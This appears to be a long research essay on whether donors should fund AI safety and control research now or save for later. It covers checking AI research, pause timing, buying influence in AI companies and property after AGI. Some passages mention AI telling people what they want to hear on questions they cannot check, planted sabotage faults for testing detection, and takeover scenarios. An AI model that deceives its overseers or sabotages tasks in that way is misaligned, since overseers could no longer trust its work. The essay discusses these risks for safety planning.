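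People can check an AI's research in two ways. They can examine the result, perhaps with AI systems that break the task into smaller parts or are trained on the verdicts of a slower, more careful review. They can also examine the process that produced it. They do this by studying what goes on inside the AI and how it behaves on tasks they can check, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. The second kind of evidence matters a good deal even among people. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has reason to think the colleague was trying to get the answer right, but may not have reason to think the same of an AI.

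How well such checks work depends on the subject. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds.

- In some work, success is a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. AI is easiest to train and check here.
- Most experimental science needs more judgement, but people can test a claim with further experiments, and they have a good record of agreeing on what has been learned. Much alignment research is of this kind.
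- Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue. Examples include theories of what an agent is, and overall arguments that a system is safe. People have a weak record of judging such work and often go on disagreeing.

Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental research first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check AI work, and people could use the best methods to check conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test.

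The plan is sensible, but it depends on whether methods that work on questions people can check also work on questions they can't. An AI that argues honestly about experiments might still tell people what they want to hear about philosophy, where they couldn't catch it. Commercial pressure helps with part of this problem, because companies also need to check AI work in biology, engineering and business. But a bad business plan eventually loses money, while a wrong argument that a powerful system is safe may go unnoticed until the system is in use.

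### Whether enough time would remain

AI systems reliable enough to do this research could still arrive too late. Carlsmith counts a lack of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail, along with a lack of computing power, money and staff. He has no fancy answer to these problems. He says people have to do the work and make time for it, which makes holding back AI development extremely important.

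Speeding up alignment research with AI doesn't help if AI speeds up capabilities research equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that at today's pace alignment needs ten more years and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment needs one year and dangerous AI arrives in six months, so alignment research still finishes six months late. It would finish on time only if AI sped it up at least twice as much as capabilities research, or if companies moved effort from capabilities to alignment.

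Some company leaders say they want to slow down. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on model capabilities, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures of capability and says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Pachocki suggested measuring a model's error in predicting text, but Kaplan describes drawbacks, including that this error doesn't capture what the model learns in later training.

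Companies' recent behaviour is less reassuring. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress midway through METR's assessment, which found that Anthropic had sped up. One company may be unable to slow down safely unless its rivals do too, so the call may still have been sincere. But a funder shouldn't count on a slowdown that companies have not yet agreed to. For someone who plans to leave the research to AI, what matters is the time between the first AI researchers that people can trust and the first systems they can't control. Nobody knows whether that will be years or weeks, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't estimate it.

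### What to do first and what to leave

The funder can make different decisions for different research. At least one safety researcher has wondered whether this is the wrong time for his own experimental work, since AI could probably do much of it later and people may not need it to safely use the first AI systems that do research. Work can wait if both are true of it, but not if people need the results before they can trust those first systems, however good AI later becomes at producing them.

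A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post suggested starting with problems that people must solve before AI can do research safely and usefully, problems that AI will not help solve much faster, such as very conceptual questions and policy, and problems that a few years of hard work could make much easier to hand over. A possible example of the last kind is defining what counts as a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour, which may be difficult for AI. Once people have a precise definition, AI systems can search for explanations that meet it, and people can check those explanations against it.

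A problem is easier to hand over to AI systems if it splits into separate projects that many of them can work on at once. Extra AI workers help much less if the work is a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Early AI systems also need tasks they can finish, so they can help sooner with a problem that splits into pieces of a few hours than with one whose smallest pieces take weeks.

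Knowing what success looks like is also important. Interpretability researchers could once get impressive-looking results by explaining perhaps half of some behaviour inside a model, but the part that matters for safety may be in the last 1%. AI could produce thousands of such results without making anyone safer.

By these standards, large engineering projects with clear measures of success are the best projects to save money for. Tests for sabotage, monitoring methods and clear definitions are the best work to fund early. It is less clear when to fund conceptual research. People should do it early because they may not be able to check an AI's version, but they also disagree about which existing conceptual research is good, so a funder who pays for it now would also have trouble judging it.

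Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, gives another reason to fund research now. Even a research programme that people have no hope of finishing can guide what later AI systems work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. Nesov has in mind slow subjects such as agent foundations, which by this argument would still have some value if AI comes early.

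Commenters raised good objections. One thought that short timelines still cut the value of such work by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from the safety of existing systems. A wrong theory could also misdirect a great deal of AI labour. And researchers who have spent years on a theory have an obvious motive to believe it will be useful after all. A funder can partly address these objections by paying for short, clear accounts of the open problems, including why earlier attempts failed, and spending much less on extending the theory.

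The commenters also disagreed about who will decide what the AI systems research. One expected company leaders to decide and to give no AI labour to programmes they don't respect, so researchers should work on their credibility now. Another replied that several companies have nearly equal models and sell access to them, so independent researchers can use those. That is true of ordinary use today, but companies own most of the computing power and may keep more of it, or their best models, for themselves once AI research becomes very valuable. A funder who had saved money to buy AI labour could then find little for sale.

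### Challenges that come too early for AI help

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a stronger form of deferral, in which people need to solve only alignment before superintelligence arrives. The argument is that nothing else matters if they fail, and an aligned superintelligence can deal with everything else if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general rule but accept it for some problems. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they would still like a few people to build expertise in it.

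Some challenges will arrive before AI can help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company. If it succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, because seizing control is easier when AI is helping people who already have power than when it is acting alone.

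The chance to act on other challenges comes well before the challenges themselves. Countries are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and even a superintelligence may not be able to hurry the people involved. Leaders need time to learn about a subject before they can make good decisions about it, and those in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have been chosen years earlier.

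Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Both could then gain from a promise to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to agree.

Most of these examples concern power and law, where a funder would be buying influence, but the same reasoning applies to control research. People and weaker AI systems will have to do at least the work of aligning the first superintelligence, because there will be no aligned superintelligence to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that early work, such as collecting good data and stating the questions clearly, can make AI useful for a particular problem sooner. They think gaining even a few months could be enormously valuable when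 everything is changing fast. For control research, a funder could pay experts now to grade examples of good and bad alignment research, since Carlsmith expects a shortage of such data.

### When safety research protects most

If later research is more productive, funders have to weigh that gain against the dangers left unaddressed in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs the two for an AI company during an 18-month takeoff. The takeoff starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At some point the company pauses work on making its models more capable for a year and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It then resumes development as before, a year behind schedule.

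Starting the pause later may make the research more productive, because the company will have better models. The findings may also be less likely to go out of date, because there will be less time for AI to change before they are needed. But the company goes without those findings in the earlier months, and it runs a more dangerous model during the pause.

Let t₁ be an early starting date for the pause, t₂ a later one and T the end of the takeoff. Starting later is safer if

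∫[t₂ to T] λ(u) × (e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))) du > ∫[t₁ to t₂] λ(u) × (1 − e^(−z₁(u))) du + E₂ − E₁

where λ(u) is the rate of danger at date u without the pause, and z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the extra safety knowledge from the early and late pauses that is still useful at that date. Each 0.69 of knowledge halves the danger. E₁ and E₂ are the danger that the company runs during each pause. The left side is the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost before t₂, plus any extra danger during the later pause.

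In a hypothetical case, the total danger without a pause is 0.2 before t₂ and 1.0 after it. An early pause would cut the danger to 30% before t₂ but only to 40% after it, because some of the knowledge fades. A late pause would cut the danger after t₂ to 25%, but would be 0.02 more dangerous than the early one while it lasts. Compared with pausing early, waiting would reduce the danger after t₂ by 1.0 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.15 but increase the rest by 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.02 = 0.16. The company should therefore pause early, though the advantage is small.

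In Gan's comparison, delaying a pause makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive during the takeoff and early knowledge also fades, and even then the benefit is about three percentage points. The comparison assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If productivity triples and half of what people learn early has faded by the end, pausing immediately lowers that chance by 44.8 points, to about 30%, while pausing at the best time, 9.2 months in, lowers it by 47.9 points, to about 27%. If productivity triples but nothing fades, the best time to pause is immediately. If half the knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, the best time is 2.1 months in, with a negligible gain over pausing immediately.

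Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's main scenario falls in the last three months of the takeoff. With constant productivity and no fading, a pause of this kind that starts after month 16.7 makes catastrophe more likely, because the company is already running a very dangerous model by then and little danger is left to prevent. Someone who can't tell exactly how far the takeoff has gone should therefore err on the early side.

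A donor is in a worse position to wait than the company in Gan's model, because saving money doesn't stop AI development. If research starts nine months into an 18-month takeoff, researchers have only nine months to produce results and get companies to use them. The company in the model would have had a year of research before development resumed.

All these figures depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan warns that no one knows this. The model assumes that a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. This value is worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of strict risk limits could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which Gan treats as a reason for optimism but not as a number that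 a regulator can use. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm, because people spend longer with dangerous systems without learning anything that protects them. In that case, one of the rules Gan tested would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A funder could pay for a first measurement now. An outside group could plant hidden faults in a model, such as a habit of sabotaging certain tasks, and give a team of human researchers and a team of AI systems the same budget to find and remove them. Repeating the trial on each new generation of models would show how fast AI systems are catching up with human researchers. Trying the old methods on the new models would show how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trial wouldn't provide Gan's missing number, but it would help the funder decide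 how much research to leave until later.

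## Saving to buy influence later

A funder can also save money to buy influence over AI later, rather than to fund research. Researchers will usually accept a grant whenever it comes, but the people who control AI may not want to sell any of their control, or may sell it only before the funder is ready to buy.

Such a fund could aim for shares in AI companies, computing power, political influence, or a share of the world's resources after transformative AI. The first three are available today, but the last will be for sale only after transformative AI arrives, if ever.

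### What is for sale, and when

Shares in the leading AI companies have become easier to buy. In June 2025, anyone could own part of Alphabet or Meta, but only large institutions were likely to get a direct stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. It expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

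The buyers got a claim on profits but almost no control. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." But if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, the public would choose only three directors.

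Price is another obstacle. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, the whole company is worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so $100 million buys about 0.007% of it.

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which money could buy votes as well as profits. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people, charities and governments around the world. His example has three kinds of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the first kind, while citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies, and a wide spread of powerful owners would give them a reason to keep the promise. Anthropic's listing has moved the company towards this model in who owns its profits, but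 hardly at all in who controls it.

Governments could also block a purchase. The United States reviews foreign investments and can refuse them or limit the buyer's voting rights. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more vulnerable to nationalisation than arms manufacturers, because they could earn enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for lost jobs. A saver who buys shares through an index fund usually gives the votes to the fund's manager. Three such managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500.

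Computing power is harder to buy in a useful form. Fortune (2026) reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, bet on electricity and computing capacity through listed companies such as Bloom Energy and CoreWeave. Shares like these earn money if computing power becomes scarce, but they don't entitle the owner to use any machines. To get that access, a fund has to buy chips or rent capacity in competition with very large customers. Anthropic alone has long-term commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In an emergency, the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill its orders first. A funder who wants machine time at a critical moment should probably sign a contract well in advance, as Anthropic does.

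Suppliers may have more influence than shareholders. Several chip companies bought non-voting shares in Anthropic, but their contracts also give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. An ordinary charity can't become a chip supplier, but it could pay for research and advocacy on where countries build chip factories. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan will have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because everyone will need chips and the factories take a long time to build.

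Funders can buy political influence in any year, but much of it takes years to build. Arms manufacturers, for example, protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. Bostrom also expects that if AI advances very quickly, rule-making will be too slow and more will depend on the judgement of whoever holds the key positions. By then, it would be too late for a funder to get anyone into those positions. This is a strong reason to buy political influence early, even for a funder who would defer all other spending.

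### Why savings might keep their power

Hanson points out that savings have bought past generations comfort but not power, which counts against saving to buy a share of the world after transformative AI. In 2014, Paul Christiano offered an explanation for this pattern and a reason AI might end it.

He started from a simple model that he knew didn't fit the world so far. In it, resources produce more resources, and whoever controls them this year controls what they produce next year. If everybody reinvests everything, the world grows but nobody's share changes, so someone who owns 1% today will still own 1% in a thousand years. If some people consume part of their returns, their share shrinks, and the most patient investors eventually own nearly everything.

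Suppose a patient fund starts with a share x of the world's wealth and reinvests its whole return, r, while everyone else reinvests only a fraction f of theirs. After t years, the fund's wealth divided by everyone else's is

x/(1 − x) × ((1 + r)/(1 + f × r))^t

With invented figures of 1% for x and 60% for f, the fund would own half the world after about 239 years if returns were 5% a year. In a fast-growing economy with returns of 50% a year, it would take only 32 years.

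The model has failed until now because the most important resource is people, and no owner controls the people of the next generation, who earn most of the income and decide how to use it. But if machines did all the work, whoever owned the machines would also own what they made, including more machines. Christiano found it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI would have very long-lasting consequences. He also warned that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values during the same transition.

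In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would let saving concentrate wealth much further than it has so far. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. This has limited how far inequality can grow from saving alone. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Machines that can replace workers completely would remove this limit, because each new machine would be useful without anyone to operate it. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when such machines arrived and saved the most, or to their heirs, unless a global tax on capital, unprecedented generosity or some great shock prevented it.

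A small charity might not be among the winners. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If the best investments stay private, a fund could reinvest all its returns in public shares and still lose ground to richer investors. It might also lose ground to AIs. In June 2026, Patel interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas about, among other things, what would happen if some people or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. In Christiano's model, an AI that consumed nothing would grow richer relative to every human owner who consumed something.

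### The dispute over capital after AGI

Rudolf Laine started a debate in December 2024 with an essay claiming that capital would, by default, matter more than ever after AGI. He argued that rich people could buy results directly from machines, while everyone else would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Nobody could rise through exceptional work, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose labour they no longer used.

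Laine said this wasn't advice to save, though many readers took it that way. He thought the present was an unusually good time to change the world through hard work, because the world might soon become much harder to change. He opposed giving up neglected work on AI to accumulate money. Even for people who don't work on AI, he would put social connections ahead of savings, because connections also help in a highly political world where money alone doesn't.

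One critic answered that capital would become a useless category because, once AI can supply labour, value would move to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. An ice cream truck and a rare-earth refinery are both capital, but AI would affect their value very differently. Laine replied that chip factories and power plants are capital too. That is true, but the critic's point is more useful to a saver, who has to choose particular things to own. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about cheap houses, which are a large part of many poorer Americans' wealth but do nothing to help produce computers or robots.

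Another writer accepted that capital would become more valuable but doubted that ordinary owners could keep it. Share ownership depends on records, and AI is making records, recordings and messages easy to fake. Someone could take a person's investments and leave the owner with no evidence that a court would trust. On this view, people can live off investments after AGI only if humans survive, keep control of AI, and still have institutions that can establish who owns what.

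The most important objection for a philanthropist is Kokotajlo's point that nearly all the world's wealth will still be unspent after AGI, because most people save by default. Anyone who wants to influence how society uses its resources then will compete with all of that wealth. By contrast, very few people are spending money now to influence how companies develop AI or what values they give it.

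### One million dollars in two contests

A participant in the same discussion quantified this comparison. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is 2 parts in a billion of it. If donors will spend about $10 billion on AI safety before the important decisions become permanent, $1 million is 1 part in 10,000 of that. By this simple count, $1 million is 50,000 times as large a share of that spending as of the wealth it would compete with later.

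The count exaggerates the advantage of spending now, because spending $10 billion doesn't give donors control over how AI turns out. The participant guessed that a second $10 billion might lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about one percentage point. Donors who save, meanwhile, might later have at least ten times as much influence as their share of wealth suggests. Less than 3% of today's income goes to broadly altruistic purposes, and very little of that to the distant future, so a donor who cares about distant resources could trade with the many people who mainly want things close to home.

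| Figure included | Advantage of spending $1 million now |
|---|---|
| Share of $10 billion compared with share of $500 trillion | 50,000 to 1 |
| A second $10 billion removes only one percentage point of risk | 500 to 1 |
| Saved wealth buys ten times its share of influence | 50 to 1 |

The participant rounded the answer to about 100 to 1 in favour of donating now. In general, the advantage is

(D × W) / (B × g × a × p)

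where D is the risk that doubling today's spending would remove, W is world wealth, and B is the money already competing to shape AI. The fund's share of world wealth grows by a factor g before it spends, each share of wealth buys a times as much influence, and p is the chance that the fund still owns its money and can use it. The table sets g and p to 1.

The comparison treats a one-point cut in the risk of catastrophe as being as valuable as influence over 1% of the world's later resources. That seems reasonable if the fund would use its share well and other owners would waste theirs. If other owners would use their resources almost as well, the saved money is worth much less. D is the least well supported number, because nobody has measured what $10 billion of safety work achieves. The result is proportional to D.

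### What would reverse the result

| Change to the figures | Advantage of spending now |
|---|---|
| The fund's share of world wealth grows 50-fold first | 1 to 1 |
| A second $10 billion removes 0.01 points of risk | 1 to 2 |
| $80 billion is already competing to shape AI | About 6 to 1 |
| The fund has a 10% chance of keeping its savings | 500 to 1 |

The $80 billion case is plausible, because the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If all of that were spent on making AI safer, and doubling the larger total still removed one point of risk, each further dollar would achieve an eighth as much. Spending now would still be better, but by a margin well within the error of these guesses.

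Above-market returns could reverse the result. A fund that earned 30% a year while world wealth grew by 5% would increase its share of world wealth 50-fold in about 18 years. Some investors have done much better. Anthropic was worth around $1 billion in its early days and $965 billion by May 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, 2026). New shares diluted the early investors' stakes, so their money grew by less than the company's value did, but still by far more than 50-fold.

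Nobody can plan on such a result. Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly gained 439% in the first half of 2026, but Sen and Saini of Reuters write that its portfolio lost 67% of its value in July. If both figures measure the same investment, somebody who had been in the fund since January was still about 78% ahead, while somebody who joined at the end of June lost two-thirds of their money. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund had borrowed to invest and had to sell nearly all its public shares when its banks demanded cash, just before the market recovered. A saver who borrows to invest could lose most of their money in the same way, even if they are right about AI.

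High returns also support investing for a while more than they support waiting until after transformative AI. An early Anthropic investor who sells shares and donates the money now can use it while the contest for influence is smaller and each dollar has more effect. Waiting longer is worthwhile only if the further gain outweighs both the risk of being too late and any rise in the price of influence as other wealthy people start competing for it.

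If power were allocated permanently, even a small share could be very valuable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make a permanent allocation possible, because an AI could stay faithful to fixed goals for far longer than any person or organisation has. If the main economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs, it could defend itself against rebellion and pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

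Space could be the largest resource that anyone allocates. The sun emits about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, and nearly all other resources lie outside the solar system. Forethought warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and become permanently dominant without a war.

Permanence favours saving if someone sells lasting shares of space and the fund can afford to bid. It isn't enough by itself, because a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would also be permanent. If governments divide space by treaty, or whoever arrives first takes it, the savings won't buy a share, and the money would have done more good if spent while people were still writing the rules. Those rules are unsettled today. It's unclear which private uses of space the Outer Space Treaty forbids, and the United States is very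 permissive towards private extraction of space resources.

Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, and thinks an advocate might meet little resistance. By the earlier figures, $10 million saved until after transformative AI would buy influence over about 1 part in 5 million of later resources. If the same money had one chance in a thousand of making the whole allocation 1% better, it would do 50 times as much good as a campaign. (The odds are invented, but they are not demanding.)

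Temporary agreements would be better for a fund that saves its money, because each renewal would give it another chance to buy influence. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international satellite project, started this way, under interim agreements, and negotiated permanent ones later.

Scott Alexander makes a more general argument against saving in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026). He thinks a future in which a few rich people own everything is a narrow band of possibilities between annihilation and plenty for all. But if it does happen, and the next few years are the last in which anyone can become rich, he argues that they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, because anyone who could still change it could get paid to do so, or to stop. This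 is somewhat overstated, since there are many valuable changes nobody would pay for. But it shows that a saver who expects a permanent order can't also assume there will be plenty of time to influence it.

### Whether ownership would survive

The post *on owning galaxies* disputes that today's shares will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. People own things only because some power, usually a state, defends their claims. A superintelligence stronger than every state would have no need to honour those claims, and the post compares human owners with the Aztecs, whose wealth didn't protect them from Spanish soldiers. Several AIs might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but people would not be parties to that agreement. Even an AI that cared about humanity might have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

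Alexander replied that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but that one kind of successful alignment would preserve property. Companies now try to train their models to follow a written specification that requires them to serve users, obey the law and accept certain corrections from the company. If that method works for much stronger systems, today's laws and institutions could carry over into the new economy. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would have little time to design replacements.

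Another participant pointed out that a small oversight committee ends up in control in a scenario Alexander had recommended. Its members might displace the shareholders, much as industrialists once displaced aristocrats. Alexander answered that no executive could take over without help from other powerful people, some of them perhaps large shareholders, who would have reasons to keep money in use. This argument is less reassuring for a charity that owns 0.007% of an AI company than for someone who owns 5%.

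Ben Thompson criticised Trammell and Patel along similar lines in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees a contradiction in assuming that AI dominates everything while property law stays the same. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that key assumptions in such economic debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd. One such assumption is that property will stay secure, which Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires but their economics can't establish.

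Kokotajlo listed several other ways savings could lose their value. A central authority might plan the economy without money, a war over AGI might destroy the owner or the assets, or the favour of whoever runs the leading AI project might matter more than wealth. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that people keep control of AI and, if they do, a 50% chance that the fund's property survives. Savings then keep 40% of their expected value, and the advantage of spending now over saving rises from 50:1 to 125:1. A modest revision to D would change the ratio more than this, so a funder could be fairly optimistic about property rights and still decide against saving.

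A philanthropist has reason to consider futures in which AI control fails and everyone dies, because they may be able to make those futures less likely. One participant argued that people making personal plans can mostly ignore such futures, since no savings would help them there, and this is sensible advice for a household that can't change the odds. Control research does most of its good by preventing these futures. Influence acquired beforehand, such as a vote on a company's board or a role in writing a law, could also help prevent them. Waiting to buy a share of the world's resources until after control has failed wouldn't help, because there would probably be nothing to buy.

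### When a stake adds to the danger

An investor can make AI riskier by buying a stake in an AI company. Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion. A big reason was that investing would have signalled approval of the company. Somebody later asked whether he regretted missing what was by then a 350-fold gain. Dai said he didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify people to fund who won't do more harm than good. He gave Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse.

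Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did invest in Anthropic's first round. He too had worried about signalling approval, and had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky. Tallinn said that the world doesn't seem obviously better if he imagines having refused, though the difference might not be visible yet. A critic of the investment agreed that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway. But Tallinn accepted that the objection is fairer if an investor considers what happens when everyone who reasons the same way invests. The combined money and reputations of many cautious investors could help a company grow much faster, even if one such investor's money may change nothing.

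The earlier figures imply that $1 million of safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly one in a million. If $1 million invested in an AI company grows 100-fold and all of it then goes to equally good safety work, it lowers the risk by roughly one in 10,000. The investment does net harm if it raises the risk by more than that, whether by speeding up the company, attracting other investors or making the investor reluctant to criticise it. A small investor is unlikely to have so large an effect, but an early and respected one might do net harm, especially if the gains are smaller than hoped.

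How much the fund's investment helps the company depends on how the fund buys its stake. Money in an early funding round goes straight to the company, while money spent on Anthropic shares on the stock market goes to another investor. Strong demand for the shares still makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but this helps the company much less. The critic also suggested that investors publish their worries about a company before they invest, so that prospective employees can see them and the company's leaders have public concerns to answer.

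A fund full of AI shares would still have a conflict of interest after publishing those worries. It would probably lose money if AI companies slowed down for safety, so its managers would have a reason to hope against a slowdown. The fund could let people with no stake in its returns decide which laws and research it supports.

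## Setting a yearly spending schedule

The four-factor test shows whether one more dollar would do more good now or later. A large fund can't use it to divide its whole budget across years, because the first grant a fund makes in a year usually does more good than the hundredth. Such a fund needs a spending schedule, a plan for what share of its money to spend each year.

### A fund that can spend twice

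Suppose a fund can spend money now and once more later. It spends a share x now, and the rest grows by a factor g. With probability p, AI arrives before the second date and the saved money achieves nothing. Results rise with the square root of spending, so it takes four times the money to achieve twice as much. The expected result is

√x + (1 − p)√(g(1 − x))

At the best split, moving a dollar from one date to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

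x = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)²g)

In an example with invented inputs, a fund whose savings double should spend 38% now if AI has a 10% chance of arriving first, and 67% if the chance is 50%. In both cases, the fund should spend some money now and save the rest, because the first dollars spent at either date do the most good.

| Plan | Expected result if p = 10% | Expected result if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
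| Best split | 1.62 | 1.22 |
| Half now, half later | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| Everything now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything later | 1.27 | 0.71 |

A funder who has no idea what p is and spends half now loses less than 2% in both cases. Spending everything on one date loses between 18% and 42%, so avoiding the extremes matters much more than estimating p exactly.

The split also depends on how much people will learn. If what they learn lets them get k times as much from the same spending later, (1 − p) in the formula becomes (1 − p)k. With p at 50% and k at 1.5, the share to spend now falls from 67% to 47%.

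### Patient philanthropy

Some philanthropists would wait far longer than a few years. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is an interview about investing for decades or centuries before giving. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. Trammell argues that patient investors can earn such returns partly because most people are impatient. For example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so a patient buyer can get the use of the land after the first century for about a tenth of the full price. People in the future will also know more about how to do good, and some later moment will probably matter more than this one.

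Even a patient funder should spend something each year. Trammell offers a rule for a fund whose results rise with the logarithm of its yearly spending, at a time of ordinary importance. Each year, the fund should spend a share of its money equal to its yearly chance of losing the ability to do good, so a 1% chance means spending 1%. It could lose that ability through human extinction, confiscation of its money or managers who drift from its aims.

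The rate of return doesn't appear in the rule. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the future fund larger, so an extra dollar spent later adds less. When results grow with the logarithm of spending, these two effects cancel exactly. Replacing the square root with a logarithm in the two-period model likewise gives x = 1/(2 − p), which doesn't depend on g.

Trammell also distinguished dangers that money can reduce from dangers that it can't. A 1% yearly chance of extinction from an unstoppable ray from space would add just one percentage point to the spending rate. A danger that people can reduce may justify spending far more, because reducing it is a chance to do unusual good. Trammell accepted that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. If it is more than about a decade off, he thought it was again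 unclear whether to spend now or save.

The case for saving for centuries therefore gives donors little reason in 2026 to save for AI control research, unless they expect AI to come late. A more recent defence, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### Spending as the date approaches

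In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (August 2021), Michael Dickens models donors who decide once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research and how much to invest. They don't know when AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. In the model, everyone dies if AI arrives before the donors have funded enough research. Otherwise, people survive and the donors can spend whatever money is left on other good things.

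Under the model, donors should invest everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, spend about 3% a year once the median forecast date for its arrival is within a few decades, and spend more slowly if that date passes without AI. If the median date is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade.

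The rate is only five percent, despite such a close deadline, because money left over after AI arrives still has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the recommended spending was much faster, in some cases the entire fund at a certain point. A funder who accepts the low rates is therefore betting that property will survive the arrival of AI and that money will still buy something worth having.

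Dickens dropped that assumption in a newer model from May 2026, which he wrote to decide how to spend down his own charitable savings. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world. Early gifts can have compounding effects, and later ones benefit from better information. He can't tell which matters more, so he would like to give the same amount every year until the transformation. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it was ten years away, 10%. If both were equally likely, he would put half the money under each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five.

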